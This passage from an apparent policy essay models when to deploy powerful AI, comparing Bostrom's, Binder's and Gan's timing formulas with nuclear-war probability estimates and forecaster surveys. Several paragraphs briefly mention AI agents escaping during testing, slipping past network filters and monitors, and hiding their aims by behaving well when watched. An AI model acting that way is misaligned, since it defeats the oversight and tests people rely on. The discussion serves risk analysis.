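The same tools could also raise the hazard through misuse and bad advice. If they doubled it to 0.2%, the threshold would rise to 2% and the best wait would fall to 16 years. AI that speeds up safety research would also shorten the wait, unlike AI that prevents wars. If it doubled λ to 20% and left the hazard at 0.1%, developers should again deploy at a risk of about 0.5%, but they would reach that level in 15 years instead of 30.

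### How ageing drives Bostrom's results

Bostrom applies similar reasoning to all causes of death, and reaches far more permissive conclusions. He counts only the interests of people who already exist, which is a disputed choice. The average person alive today, he assumes, has 40 years left, which corresponds to a mortality rate of 2.5% a year. A successful superintelligence would develop treatments that gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, and so a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only alternatives are to launch now or never, launching increases life expectancy when

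*(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40*

This holds for any risk of killing everyone below about 97%.

The general rule also allows for the quality of life. Let *m*₀ and *m*₁ be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching is worthwhile if

*x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) ÷ (q₁ × m₀)*

If life after the launch were twice as good, the threshold would rise only from 97% to nearly 99%. The length of life matters much more. If the launch added 20 years to the average life instead of 1,360, and quality stayed the same, the threshold would be 33%.

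Most of the benefit in this calculation comes from medicine. Suppose the system could not slow ageing and only removed a 0.1% yearly risk of catastrophe. Total yearly mortality would fall from 2.5% to 2.4%, life expectancy would rise from 40 years to just under 42, and the threshold would be 4% instead of 97%.

For an AI adviser, the threshold may be even lower than 4%. In the earlier example, advice reduced the annual risk of catastrophe by 0.05 percentage points. This gives a threshold of 2% if each of those catastrophes would have killed everyone, or 0.2% if each would have killed one person in ten. The 97% figure comes from an argument about curing ageing, so it does not justify the risks of an AI that mainly gives advice.

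Bostrom's model of timing has the same structure as Binder's. When waiting makes the system safer at a rate λ, the best moment to launch is when

*x = (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + λ)*

The table applies both writers' formulas with λ at 10% a year. The middle row is an original calculation with Bostrom's formula.

| What a successful launch would remove | Highest acceptable risk, now or never | Risk at the best launch date | Best wait from a 10% risk | Best wait from a 50% risk |
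|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all mortality (Bostrom) | 97% | 19% | None | 9 years |
| A 0.1% catastrophe hazard, measured in years of life | 4% | 0.8% | 25 years | 41 years |
| A 0.1% extinction hazard, measured by humanity's survival (Binder) | Just under 100% | 1% | 23 years | 39 years |

In every row, the acceptable risk is much lower when waiting is possible. Even with the full medical benefit, a 50% risk is then a reason to wait nine years, although it would be worth taking if the alternative were never to launch.

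Whether the benefits include medicine matters more than which formula is used, and it also determines how much advisory tools affect the date. In Binder's model, halving the catastrophe hazard adds seven years to the best wait. In Bostrom's, the same halving lowers total mortality only from 2.5% to 2.45%, and from a starting risk of 50% it adds about two months to the wait.

Bostrom finds that very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch. With a starting risk of 50%, his formula gives no wait if safety work removes 1% of the remaining risk each year, about nine years if it removes 10%, and less than two years if it removes 90%. The longest waits come at intermediate rates, where progress is fast enough to justify waiting but slow enough that the work takes years. Later versions of the model add discounting and risk aversion, which change the dates but not this pattern.

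### A short pause after the system is built

The pace of safety research probably varies over time. Bostrom divides the time before launch into phases. In the first, the powerful system doesn't exist yet, so researchers have to work on weaker ones and guess which methods will carry over. Once it exists, they can test it directly and use it to help with the research. He expects very rapid progress for a few weeks or months, fast progress for perhaps another year, several years at about the first phase's rate, and very slow progress after that.

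An invented example shows why a short pause is often best. Suppose a system carries a 20% risk on the day it is ready. Safety work reduces the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first three months, to 14.8%, and then by 50% over the next year, to 7.4%. After that, progress slows to 10% a year. Under Bostrom's formula, developers should launch once the risk is below a threshold that depends on the rate of progress. The threshold is 2% in the first phase and 3% in the second, so they should wait through both. It rises to about 19% when progress slows, so they should launch then, after a pause of 15 months.

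If the system removed only a catastrophe hazard of 0.1% a year, the threshold at the slower rate would be 0.8%. A risk of 7.4% would be far too high, so the pause would not be short. Bostrom's short pauses therefore depend on the same assumption about ageing as his 97% threshold.

He also considers speeding up the first phase. If the most productive safety research can happen only after the system exists, developers may do better to build it sooner and then pause. In one of his scenarios, where the system would normally be ready in five years, the best time to launch can be after only 1.3 years. He summarises the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The strategy would fail badly if developers hurried to build the system and competition then prevented the pause.

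### If the death rate changes first

The world may become safer or more dangerous while developers wait. Near-superintelligent systems could spread the ability to make biological weapons or raise the stakes of a conflict between states. They could also speed up medical research, but new treatments need long trials and take years to reach most people. Bostrom therefore thinks a sudden change in mortality around this time would more likely be a rise than a fall.

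When the death rate is higher, more people die during a pause. Doubling mortality to 5% a year somewhat shortens the best pauses in Bostrom's model. Lowering it at once to the 0.07% that a successful launch would bring lengthens them, but usually not dramatically, because safety progress has slowed by then and his discount rate of 3% a year still counts against delay. If the discount rate is lower and the remaining risk is high, the best pause can be very long.

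An expected improvement can justify waiting even before it arrives. Bostrom imagines that people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years for a much safer system would then expose them to about as much risk of death as waiting less than ten years does today. Narrow medical AI could therefore remove part of the reason for accepting a dangerous general system, as good crisis advice does in Binder's model, but on a larger scale.

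### Launching on evidence

A fixed launch date makes little sense if researchers will learn how dangerous the system is. Bostrom models this learning with tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk. He starts with seven equally likely values for that risk, from 1% to 99%, which average 50%. If we ignore any safety progress between tests, one pass lowers the average to about 20%, and one failure raises it to about 80%. The best plan is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and to keep working on it if it fails.

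These tests separate terrible systems from tolerable ones fairly well, but they usually cannot distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. They also work only if a dangerous system behaves dangerously when tested, which a system hiding its aims would not do. Bostrom adds that testing is useful only if the people in charge are willing to delay when the results are bad.

### Danger during the pause itself

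In Bostrom's basic model, a finished system does no harm until its launch, but the break-ins and escapes that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in 2026 happened during testing and training. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models AI as creating both state and transition risks. Running a system of a given capability creates a hazard every month, which is a state risk. Training a stronger system creates a transition risk that depends on how much capability increases, not how quickly.

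For a path with no safety research, the cumulative hazard is

*sum over capability levels of (monthly hazard × months spent at that level) + sum of the transition risks*

Slowing down increases the risk that builds up each year and leaves the one-time risk unchanged. A pause stops new transition risk while it lasts, but existing models keep running. On this accounting, delay is useful only if people learn something during it that makes later models safer.

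Gan illustrates this with a scenario based on judgments from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. AI goes from automating all software engineering to outperforming the best experts at nearly everything in 18 months, with a 75% chance that people irreversibly lose control. A 12-month pause at the start adds a cumulative hazard of only 0.018, because the early models are weak. The safety knowledge gained reduces the later hazard from 1.386 to 0.493, which brings the total to 0.511, or a 40% chance of catastrophe. However, Gan chose a value for the productivity of safety research that would produce this 40% figure, so the result does not show that a real pause would work as well.

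A late pause looks very different in this scenario, because the hazard from running the models reaches about 0.6 a month by the end of the 18 months. Pausing development for one month at that point, while customers kept using the models, would carry a roughly 40% chance of catastrophe. Bostrom favours late pauses because researchers can study the real system, and Gan's model also allows for later research being more productive. But a late pause makes sense only if developers can confine the system to a laboratory while they study it, rather than leave it running in the world.

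Gan also asks whether a regulator could promise both a monthly limit on danger and a maximum delay. The final model's hazard from operation would otherwise be 57 times the limit, so safety research would have to halve it almost six times. With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, and the full reduction would take about 17. The deadline allows 30 months for all of development. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could meet both the limit and the deadline.

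One plan that could keep them devotes a year entirely to safety research, then follows the original development path using a smaller share of a larger supply of computing power. It works if research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At that level, the chance of catastrophe would be 8%, compared with 75% for full-speed development in the main scenario. The regulator would have to choose the policy without knowing how productive the research would be, which is the unknown λ in Binder's rule.

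### Why faster technology can lower the total risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner study technology as a whole rather than a single launch. In their first model, the hazard depends only on how advanced technology is. Some stages are dangerous, perhaps because many people can engineer viruses but few countries can make vaccines quickly. If the world has to pass through those stages to reach a safer one, advancing faster means spending less time in them.

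Suppose two dangerous stages remain before technology makes the world safe. Each lasts 50 years, and the hazard is 0.1% a year in the first and 0.3% a year in the second. The cumulative hazard is 50 × 0.1% + 50 × 0.3%, or 0.20, which gives an 18% chance of catastrophe. If all technology advances twice as fast, each stage lasts 25 years, the cumulative hazard is 0.10, and the chance falls to 9.5%.

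The faster path looks worse at first. After 30 years, the world on that path has already spent five years in the more dangerous stage, and its chance of having suffered a catastrophe is 3.9%, compared with 3.0% on the slower path.

In general, the cumulative hazard is the sum, over every level of technology, of

*hazard at that level ÷ speed at which technology passes through it*

Moving faster makes each term smaller. But if no safe stage ever comes, the total is infinite, and speeding up temporarily only makes some of the danger come sooner.

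Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer an economic reason to expect a safer stage. As people become richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they are willing to give up more income for safety. Under good policy, the hazard can rise and then fall, as some pollution does when countries grow richer, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. In the main model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough as incomes grow. In that case, faster growth brings strict safety policy sooner. The prospect of a richer future also makes safety measures more worthwhile today.

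In their simulation, the hazard is about 0.1% a year today and peaks about 25 years from now, and humanity has about a 65% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe caused by people. If all technology jumped forward ten years at once, that chance would rise by about 0.7 percentage points. A one-off risk of about 1.1% from the jump itself would cancel the gain, so AI that brought a decade of progress would have to be less risky than that for this benefit to justify it.

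Good policy is an important assumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety measures improve on a fixed timetable, regardless of how fast technology grows. If technology grows slowly enough, the measures keep ahead of it and humanity may survive. If growth speeds up past a certain point, the hazard no longer falls fast enough, and catastrophe becomes certain.

Treaties, training and the habits of military staffs may well improve on a roughly fixed timetable. AI advisers could help institutions adapt faster, but they could also arrive before officials have learned when to trust them. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives further reasons why the later fall in risk might not happen. People may fail to coordinate, or the values of powerful AI may be locked in before anyone recognises the danger.

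### When the change itself is dangerous

Speed can have the opposite effect when the danger comes from introducing a technology. Suppose developers will eventually run ten risky experiments, each with a 1% chance of catastrophe. The total risk is about 9.6% whether they run them over five years or ten, and only cancelling some of them would lower it. But if developers learn from each experiment how to make the next one safer, running several at once will increase the risk.

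Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe this with an exponent, ζ. The yearly hazard is proportional to the speed of technological change raised to the power ζ. Moving faster also shortens the time needed to cover the same ground, so the total transition risk is proportional to speed raised to the power ζ − 1:

- If ζ is below 1, faster change lowers the total.
- If ζ is exactly 1, speed makes no difference.
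- If ζ is above 1, faster change raises the total. With ζ at 2, doubling the speed doubles the transition risk.

These results assume that policy stays fixed. The paper finds that with good policy, faster change can sometimes lower the total risk even when ζ is above 1, because a society that faces more danger at once also takes stronger precautions. A single safety measure, such as monitoring sewage for new viruses, can protect against several experiments at the same time. That benefit is smaller when every laboratory needs its own equipment.

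Most real choices involve both kinds of risk. As an invented example, suppose that at today's speed a period of technological progress carries a cumulative hazard of 0.10 from dangerous conditions and 0.02 from the changes themselves, with ζ at 2. At *v* times today's speed, the total is

*0.10 ÷ v + 0.02 × v*

The lowest total is about 0.09, at 2.2 times today's speed. At five times today's speed, the total is 0.12, the same as at today's speed. If the changes carried ten times as much risk, 0.20 instead of 0.02, the best speed would be about 70% of today's. Transition risk can therefore justify slowing down, but it does not justify stopping forever if there is any background risk that only progress can remove.

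The December 2025 version of the paper reaches the same general conclusion. According to a passage reproduced in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter's commentary, the speed with the lowest total risk may be finite but remains positive as long as there is any state risk. The abstract adds that this speed "may easily be high". The newsletter concludes that caution belongs in steering and not in braking, but this goes further than the result, because the safest speed can still be lower than the present one if AI's transition risk is large enough.

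### Many launches

The timing models of Binder and Bostrom treat deployment as one event. If developers instead release a new generation every year, and each carries a separate 0.5% risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 20 years is 9.5%. The transition risk then recurs every year, so surviving the first launch does not bring permanent safety.

Gradual deployment may still be safer than one large launch if early failures are small enough to survive and people learn enough from them to prevent later ones.

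### A world that stays dangerous

The assumption that a successful launch makes the world safe is especially implausible for decision support. An adviser might prevent some wars but would leave others, along with pandemics and its own misuse. Over a fixed period such as a century, Binder's model needs only a small change to allow for this. If the hazard is δ before deployment and δ₁ afterwards, the threshold becomes

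*x = (δ − δ₁) ÷ (δ − δ₁ + λ)*

Only the hazard that the AI removes counts in favour of deployment. In the earlier example, advice lowered the hazard from 0.5% to 0.45% a year. Someone who applied the original rule to the whole 0.5% would accept a deployment risk of almost 5%. Under the corrected rule, they would accept only about 0.5%. If the deployment risk started at 10%, they would wait 30 years instead of seven. If misuse made the hazard higher after deployment than before, no deployment risk would be acceptable.

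### More than one decision-maker

No single person chooses when to deploy. A government that fears its own destruction may use a higher hazard than the one humanity faces. If it sees a 1% yearly chance of defeat in a nuclear war and cares only about that risk, its threshold is 9% when λ is 10%. At a deployment risk of 8%, it would deploy immediately, while under the rule for humanity as a whole it would wait another 21 years.

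Competitors also change the best choice for a careful developer. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that a reckless competitor launches a system with a fixed 10% risk, and that a successful launch by either side makes the world safe. The risk at which the careful developer should launch then rises from 1% to about 5.5%, and the best time to wait falls from 23 years to six. The developer would be accepting a risk that nobody would want if the competitor could be stopped, so an agreement that reliably restrained the competitor would be very valuable.

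Bostrom accepts that nobody can simply set the date. A leading developer could use its lead to pause, but he notes that such leads now last only a few months. A national moratorium could move development to other countries or into military programmes. An international ban could prevent that, but it would need strong enforcement and might become permanent. Hardware could keep improving during any of these pauses and cause a sudden jump in capability when the pause ended. As he says, his timing results therefore do not by themselves support a particular policy.

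### Risks that rise together

The formulas also treat the background hazard, the deployment risk and the rate of safety progress as independent, but a war could change all three at once. Suppose a conflict raises the background hazard to 1% a year and distracts safety researchers, so that λ falls from 10% to 2%. The threshold rises to 33%, and a system with a 10% risk now seems worth launching.

But the same war could make the launch more dangerous. Developers might skip tests, generals might demand fewer restrictions, and an adversary might try to steal or sabotage the system. If these pressures raised the deployment risk from 10% to 40%, waiting would again be better, but someone who updated only the background hazard would still launch.

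Advice could also lower both risks together. An adviser that reduced tension between two governments would make war less likely and make each government less afraid of falling behind in AI. Developers would then have more time for safety research and less reason to launch early. A calculation that changes only δ leaves out this benefit, so the seven extra years of waiting in the earlier example may understate how much good advice could help.

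## Comparing probabilities that rest on different evidence

The timing formulas use a yearly background hazard and a one-off risk from AI as if both were equally well known, although the evidence behind them is very different.

### Counting wars and near misses

The simplest method is to count past events. Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?* (2019) starts from one wartime use of nuclear weapons in 74 years, which gives about 1.4% a year. But in 1945 only the United States had nuclear weapons, so it had no retaliation to fear. A commentary published by CNN (2022) says that nobody has fought a nuclear war, which gives a rate of zero, but adds that the risk is obviously higher than that.

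Statisticians deal with a count of zero by starting from a prior, a belief held before looking at the record, and updating it. A uniform prior treats every yearly probability from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After *n* years without a war, the estimate is 1 ÷ (*n* + 2), or 1.2% for the 81 years since 1945. Someone who began by expecting one war in 1,000 years, and held that view as firmly as if they had watched 1,000 years go by, would now estimate 0.09%. The two estimates differ by a factor of 13 only because the priors differ.

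Uncertainty about the rate also changes long-range forecasts. *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip* extends the same yearly estimate over a century in two ways. The chance of nuclear war is 76% if the rate is fixed, but 57% if the forecaster is unsure of the rate and lowers the estimate as peaceful years go by.

Large wars are so rare that the historical record, including the last eighty years without a world war, cannot yet show whether their rate has changed. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) simulated wars at a constant rate, and most of the simulated histories contained a stretch at least as peaceful as those eighty years. On that model, there is a 43% chance per century of a war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War.

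Near misses provide more cases but are harder to interpret. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) lists 14 routes to nuclear war and 60 historical incidents, but gives no overall probability because experts disagree about how close the incidents came to nuclear war. In one, during the Cuban missile crisis, a Soviet submarine captain may have ordered his crew to ready a nuclear torpedo before another officer refused to allow the launch. Other accounts say the submarine never came close to firing.

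The record does rule out a very high chance of war per incident. If each of 60 incidents had carried a one in ten chance of war, the chance of getting through them all without one would have been about 0.2%. It would have been 55% at one in 100 and 94% at one in 1,000, so the record gives little basis for choosing between those two.

### Multiplying failures

A fault tree starts from a disaster and works back through the failures that could produce it. The analyst multiplies the probabilities of failures that must all occur to cause the disaster, and adds the yearly rates of routes that could each cause it alone.

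Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, built a fault tree for a launch by the United States or Russia in response to a false alarm. In their model, a false alarm has to arise, reach national leaders and persuade them to launch. They took the rates of false alarms from US records for 1977 to 1983. They assumed that the yearly chance of a US–Russian crisis was between zero and 6%, with 2% most likely. They ran the model 10,000 times, drawing the inputs from such ranges each time. The median yearly chance of a launch was 0.9% and the mean was 2%, and 90% of the results fell between 0.02% and 7%.

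No leader has ever launched on a false alarm, so the researchers had to estimate the chance of that from a uniform prior. They did the same for the chance that a serious false alarm reaches leaders. If serious false alarms become rarer, the model has fewer past cases in which staff stopped one, so its estimate of the chance that each new alarm reaches leaders rises. An AI system that halved the number of false alarms would therefore not halve the modelled risk.

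The model also assumes that its inputs are uncorrelated, and it omits failures nobody has thought of. Barrett and colleagues advise readers to trust the ranges and trends more than any single figure. One trend is that the median falls from 0.9% to 0.3% if both countries credibly keep their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, which gives leaders more time to resolve an alarm.

The table sets this result beside other estimates collected by Rethink Priorities.

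| Basis | Event | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| One use in 74 years | Any wartime use | 1.4% |
| Fault tree (median) | US–Russian war from a false alarm | 0.9% |
| Superforecasters, 2018 | A state's nuclear attack that kills anyone | 0.40% |
| Expert survey, 2008 | Nuclear war that kills at least a million people | 0.39% |
| Expert survey, 2015 | Any US–Russian nuclear exchange | 0.24% |

The fault tree's median probability for one route to a US–Russian war is nearly four times the 2015 experts' estimate for all routes, so at least one of them is wrong. Even with a long record to study, careful methods produce estimates that differ several-fold.

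### Chains of premises

No comparable data exist for the failures that would lead to an AI catastrophe. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith instead multiplied his own probabilities for the six premises described earlier. He got 5%, then raised his estimate to more than 10% about a year later.

When an estimate multiplies several probabilities, small changes to each can change the total a lot. If all six premises were equally likely, 61% for each would give a total of about 5%, and 68% for each would give about 10%. Few people could justify their probabilities to within seven percentage points, yet a difference of that size in every premise is enough to double the total.

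Chains can also err in a consistent direction. Each probability should assume that all the earlier premises are true, and people who find those premises hard to imagine may set the later probabilities too low. A chain also covers only one route to existential catastrophe, and Carlsmith says AI could cause one in other ways. But a persuasive story can make every step seem more likely than it is. Carlsmith warns that his numbers are subjective and that the claims he applies them to are imprecise.

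### Asking forecasters

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, partly to test whether people with opposing views could persuade each other. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 superforecasters and experts took part in four stages of forecasting and discussion over four months. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

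The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10% of humanity within five years. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the chance of extinction at 6%, while the superforecasters put them at 9% and 1%. The groups differed most over AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure from the tournament of roughly 3% for extinction caused by AI this century. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a superforecaster median of 0.38%. Few participants changed their views much, despite months of argument and a reward for persuading others.

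Superforecasters and experts did about equally well on the near-term questions, but both underestimated AI progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance, and experts an 8.6% chance, of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. This is some reason to prefer the experts' forecasts of how fast AI will progress, but not necessarily their forecasts of how dangerous it will be. Among all participants, accuracy on the near-term questions barely correlated with beliefs about long-term risk.

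The institute's newer panel separates speed from danger by asking about different scenarios. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey from May and June, the median expert gave these chances of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years:

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
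| Slow: a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: matches or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Saeri and colleagues obtained much higher figures from 272 experts in late 2025. Over three rounds, the experts saw one another's reasoning and could revise their answers. They gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if current practices continued. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities.

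Much of the gap comes from definitions. In this study, one million deaths or $100 billion in losses counted as catastrophic, while 10% of humanity is more than 800 million people. The studies also averaged answers differently. Saeri and colleagues report means, which a few high answers can raise. If nine people say 1% and one says 50%, the median is 1% but the mean is 5.9%.

Wording can matter even more. In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages and about 750,000 times lower when they answered in the form "1 in X".

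Individual estimates are even harder to check. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he thought the chance of AI killing everyone was "greater than 10 percent within the next decade". Fortune (2026) reports that he also said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026) reports that he was concerned about future systems and called the risk from current models "low". Spread evenly over ten years, a 10% risk is slightly more than 1% a year. Hubinger has inside knowledge of the technology, but his estimate is a personal judgement, not a measurement. Semafor reports that a day later Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called 10% "a not unreasonable estimate". The two opinions are not independent evidence, because both experts have read the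 same arguments and perhaps each other's work.

### What a single number leaves out

Lohn, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks a single probability mixes up randomness and ignorance. He imagines a six-sided die with three sides hidden. Of the three visible sides, one has a star and two are blank, which suggests a one in three chance of rolling a star. The actual chance could be as low as 1/6, if the hidden sides are all blank, or as high as 4/6, if they all have stars. Lohn calls the lower figure Belief, which measures the evidence for an outcome, and the upper figure Plausibility, which is one minus the evidence against it.

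Two groups that give very different probabilities may therefore agree about the evidence for a catastrophe. In Lohn's example, sceptics put the probability at 0.1% and worried experts put it at 25%. Both groups could have a Belief of 0.05% if the sceptics had strong evidence against a catastrophe and the worried experts had almost no evidence either way. Lohn recommends asking experts how strong the evidence is on each side as well as how likely the outcome is. This would show what they disagree about, but their answers would still be guesses. Lohn also accepts that different rules for combining the answers can give strange results.

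Others would keep such numbers out of policy. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that there are no similar past events to count and no theory from which to calculate the odds. *Dark Speculation* (2025) adds that nobody can list all the possible outcomes. These are good reasons to distrust precise figures, but a government that approves a powerful AI adviser still assumes that the danger is small enough, whether or not it writes down a number.

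### A ceiling on accidental launch

Regulators in other industries set a limit on risk and require operators to show that they meet it. By 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wanted fewer than one large radioactive release per million years of reactor operation. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) proposes a similar ceiling for nuclear command systems that use AI, such as a risk of accidental launch below one in 10 million a year. Each state could choose its own technology and safeguards, as long as the whole system met the limit.

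Engineers could check this with an event tree, which follows an initial error through each safeguard. Suppose a warning system reports a false threat ten times a year, and four safeguards each miss one error in 100. If the safeguards fail independently, the yearly risk that a false threat gets past all four is 10 × 0.01⁴, or one in 10 million. But if one false threat in 10,000 gets past all four, perhaps because they rely on the same model, the yearly risk is about one in 1,000.

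Existing systems might fail the test even without AI. The low end of Barrett and colleagues' range, 0.02% a year, is 2,000 times the proposed ceiling. A limit on only the risk that AI adds would be a fairer test of AI, but analysts would have to detect a change far smaller than their uncertainty about the total. Saltini and Pan accept that states may be unable to measure the risk with confidence. They think the attempt would still be useful, because it would show that promising to keep a human in the loop is not enough.

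Parts of this approach could apply to harmful agents. Developers can measure how often an agent gets past a network filter, how often a monitor misses it and how often a command to stop it fails. The incidents of 2026 included each kind of failure. However, unlike a reactor valve, an agent with hidden aims might behave better when it is being watched, and it could wait until several safeguards were weak at once. Multiplying failure rates from tests would then greatly understate the risk. Developers also have no record from which to estimate the probability of the later steps from an escape to a catastrophe. For now, a ceiling on the rate of particular containment failures seems workable, but nobody could show that an agent met a ceiling on the probability of catastrophe.

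### Where the answer changes sign

A government may not need to know a risk exactly if it can tell which side of a threshold the risk is on. If advice removes a share *s* of a yearly hazard *h* for *T* years, the one-off added risk that would cancel the benefit is approximately

*s × h × T*

This is the break-even probability. The table shows it over ten years for the low, median and high estimates from the fault tree. The shares come from the earlier example, in which advice removed 10% of the hazard, 2.5% if it was present less often, or 25% if it was present more often. For simplicity, every war in the model counts as a global catastrophe.

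| Yearly hazard | Advice removes 2.5% | Advice removes 10% | Advice removes 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.005% | 0.02% | 0.05% |
| 0.9% | 0.2% | 0.9% | 2.2% |
| 7% | 1.9% | 7.2% | 17% |

The added risk is uncertain too. If Hubinger's 10% is the total risk from AI over the decade, and the programme to build the advisers is responsible for between 1% and 30% of that risk, the programme adds between 0.1 and 3 percentage points.

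With the lowest hazard, the advisers increase risk on net even if they add only 0.1%. With the highest hazard, they reduce risk on net even if they add 3%, as long as they remove at least 10% of the hazard. In the other four cases, the net effect depends on how much risk they add. At the centre of the table, for example, they reduce risk on net if they add 0.1% but increase it if they add 3%.

The choice of average can also reverse the conclusion. The fault tree's mean of 2% gives a central break-even of about 2%, while its median gives 0.9%. If the added risk were 1.5%, the programme would look worthwhile on the mean but harmful on the median. The mean is the better guide to the expected number of catastrophes prevented, because advice does the most good if the hazard turns out to be high. But the mean also depends heavily on the top of the range, where the evidence is weakest.

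### Choosing without precise odds

A robust option does reasonably well on every plausible set of numbers. The Federation of American Scientists recommends looking for policies that remain useful across several possible futures for AI. For example, a general adviser might remove 10% of the hazard and add a 1% risk, while a narrow tool removes 5% and adds 0.005%. The tool reduces net risk at all three hazards in the table. The adviser reduces it only at the highest hazard, though by more than the tool does. A cautious government would choose the tool unless it had good reason to think the hazard was near the top of the range.

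The comparison should also consider options without AI. In the fault tree, moving the submarines removes two-thirds of the median risk, far more than either AI system.

Sometimes the best choice is to find out more first. The Federation of American Scientists suggests asking what evidence would change a policymaker's view, and whether it will arrive in time. In the central case, the break-even added risk is 0.9%. Suppose the true added risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 3%. The average is 1.55%, so the government should refuse the adviser. A test that reliably revealed the true figure would let the government accept the adviser if the added risk were 0.1%, for a gain of 0.8 percentage points. There is a 50% chance of that result, so the test is worth 0.4 points on average. If the test took two years, it would still be worth about 0.3 points, because the government could use the advice for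 the remaining eight years.

Some uncertainties are not worth trying to reduce. Another ten years without a nuclear war would lower the estimate based on a uniform prior only from 1.2% to 1.1%. Research on whether an AI system is safe could change the decision much sooner, if the tests can detect a system that hides its aims.

### The trouble with risk matrices

Many organisations compare risks on a matrix, a grid with bands of likelihood along one side and bands of severity along the other. A matrix is easy to read, but it can rank risks in the wrong order. For example, a matrix might label a 1–10% chance "unlikely", a 10–50% chance "possible", and anything from 10,000 to a million deaths "severe". A 9% chance of 900,000 deaths would then be unlikely and severe, while an 11% chance of 10,000 deaths would be possible and severe. The matrix would rank the second risk higher, although the first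 has over 70 times as many expected deaths.

The end bands of a risk matrix cause the most trouble for catastrophes. If the lowest likelihood is "below 1% a year", a 0.9% risk of nuclear war goes in the same band as a risk of one in 10 million. If the highest severity is "more than a million deaths", a regional war goes in the same band as human extinction. Some organisations make this worse by numbering the bands and multiplying the numbers, because a step from 4 to 5 may mean ten times as many deaths or a thousand times as many. A matrix also doesn't show how strong the evidence is or how the risks are related.

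### Risks that share causes

Adding up the probabilities of different risks counts some catastrophes twice. Saeri and colleagues' experts gave 18 risks at least a 10% chance each. Those chances add up to at least 180%, but a probability can't exceed 100%. If each risk had exactly a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be 85%. If they mostly described the same few disasters, that chance could be little more than 21.5%, the figure for the largest risk. The categories overlap, since an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

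The correct rule for two risks is

*P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(both)*

If the chance of an AI-related catastrophe is 10% and the chance of a catastrophic nuclear war is 8%, the chance of at least one is 18% only if the two never coincide. If nuclear wars set off by an AI error or a race to build AI account for five percentage points of each estimate, the combined chance is 13%. Some experts in the 2026 survey thought AI was becoming so involved in other dangers that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it. Others still saw large risks that had little to do with AI.

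Benefits overlap as well. Suppose an AI adviser and an independent team of analysts would each prevent half of the wars that come from misreading a rival. Together they would prevent three-quarters if their successes were independent, but only half if they caught the same mistakes. Someone comparing the risks can account for overlap by first estimating how likely the shared cause is, such as a crisis between two nuclear powers, and then how likely war, a rushed AI launch or both would be if it happened.

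## Comparing harms of different size and reach

Two people can agree on every probability and still disagree about an AI adviser, because they count different things. Suppose an adviser would remove a 1% chance of a war that kills a billion people, but would add a 0.1% chance of human extinction. With 8 billion people alive, the expected deaths are:

- **War:** 1% × 1 billion = 10 million
- **Extinction:** 0.1% × 8 billion = 8 million

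On average the adviser saves two million lives, so it looks worthwhile.

Counting future people reverses this result. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) examines Bostrom's 2013 estimate that there will be 10¹⁶ future lives if a billion people live on Earth at any time for another billion years and each lives for 100 years. A 0.1% chance of extinction then means an expected loss of 10 trillion lives, a million times the toll of the war. Even two billion future lives, about 15 years of births at today's rate, are enough to make the two risks equal.

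The comparison assumes that people recover from the war. If one such war in ten led to a permanent collapse, the risk of war would also carry a 0.1% chance of ending humanity's future. Considering future lives would then give no reason to prefer one risk over the other.

### Whether future people count

*High risk, low reward*, also by the philosopher David Thorstad, describes Derek Parfit's comparison between a war that kills 99% of humanity and one that kills everyone. Parfit thought the second would be many times worse, although it kills only slightly more people, because it also prevents all future lives.

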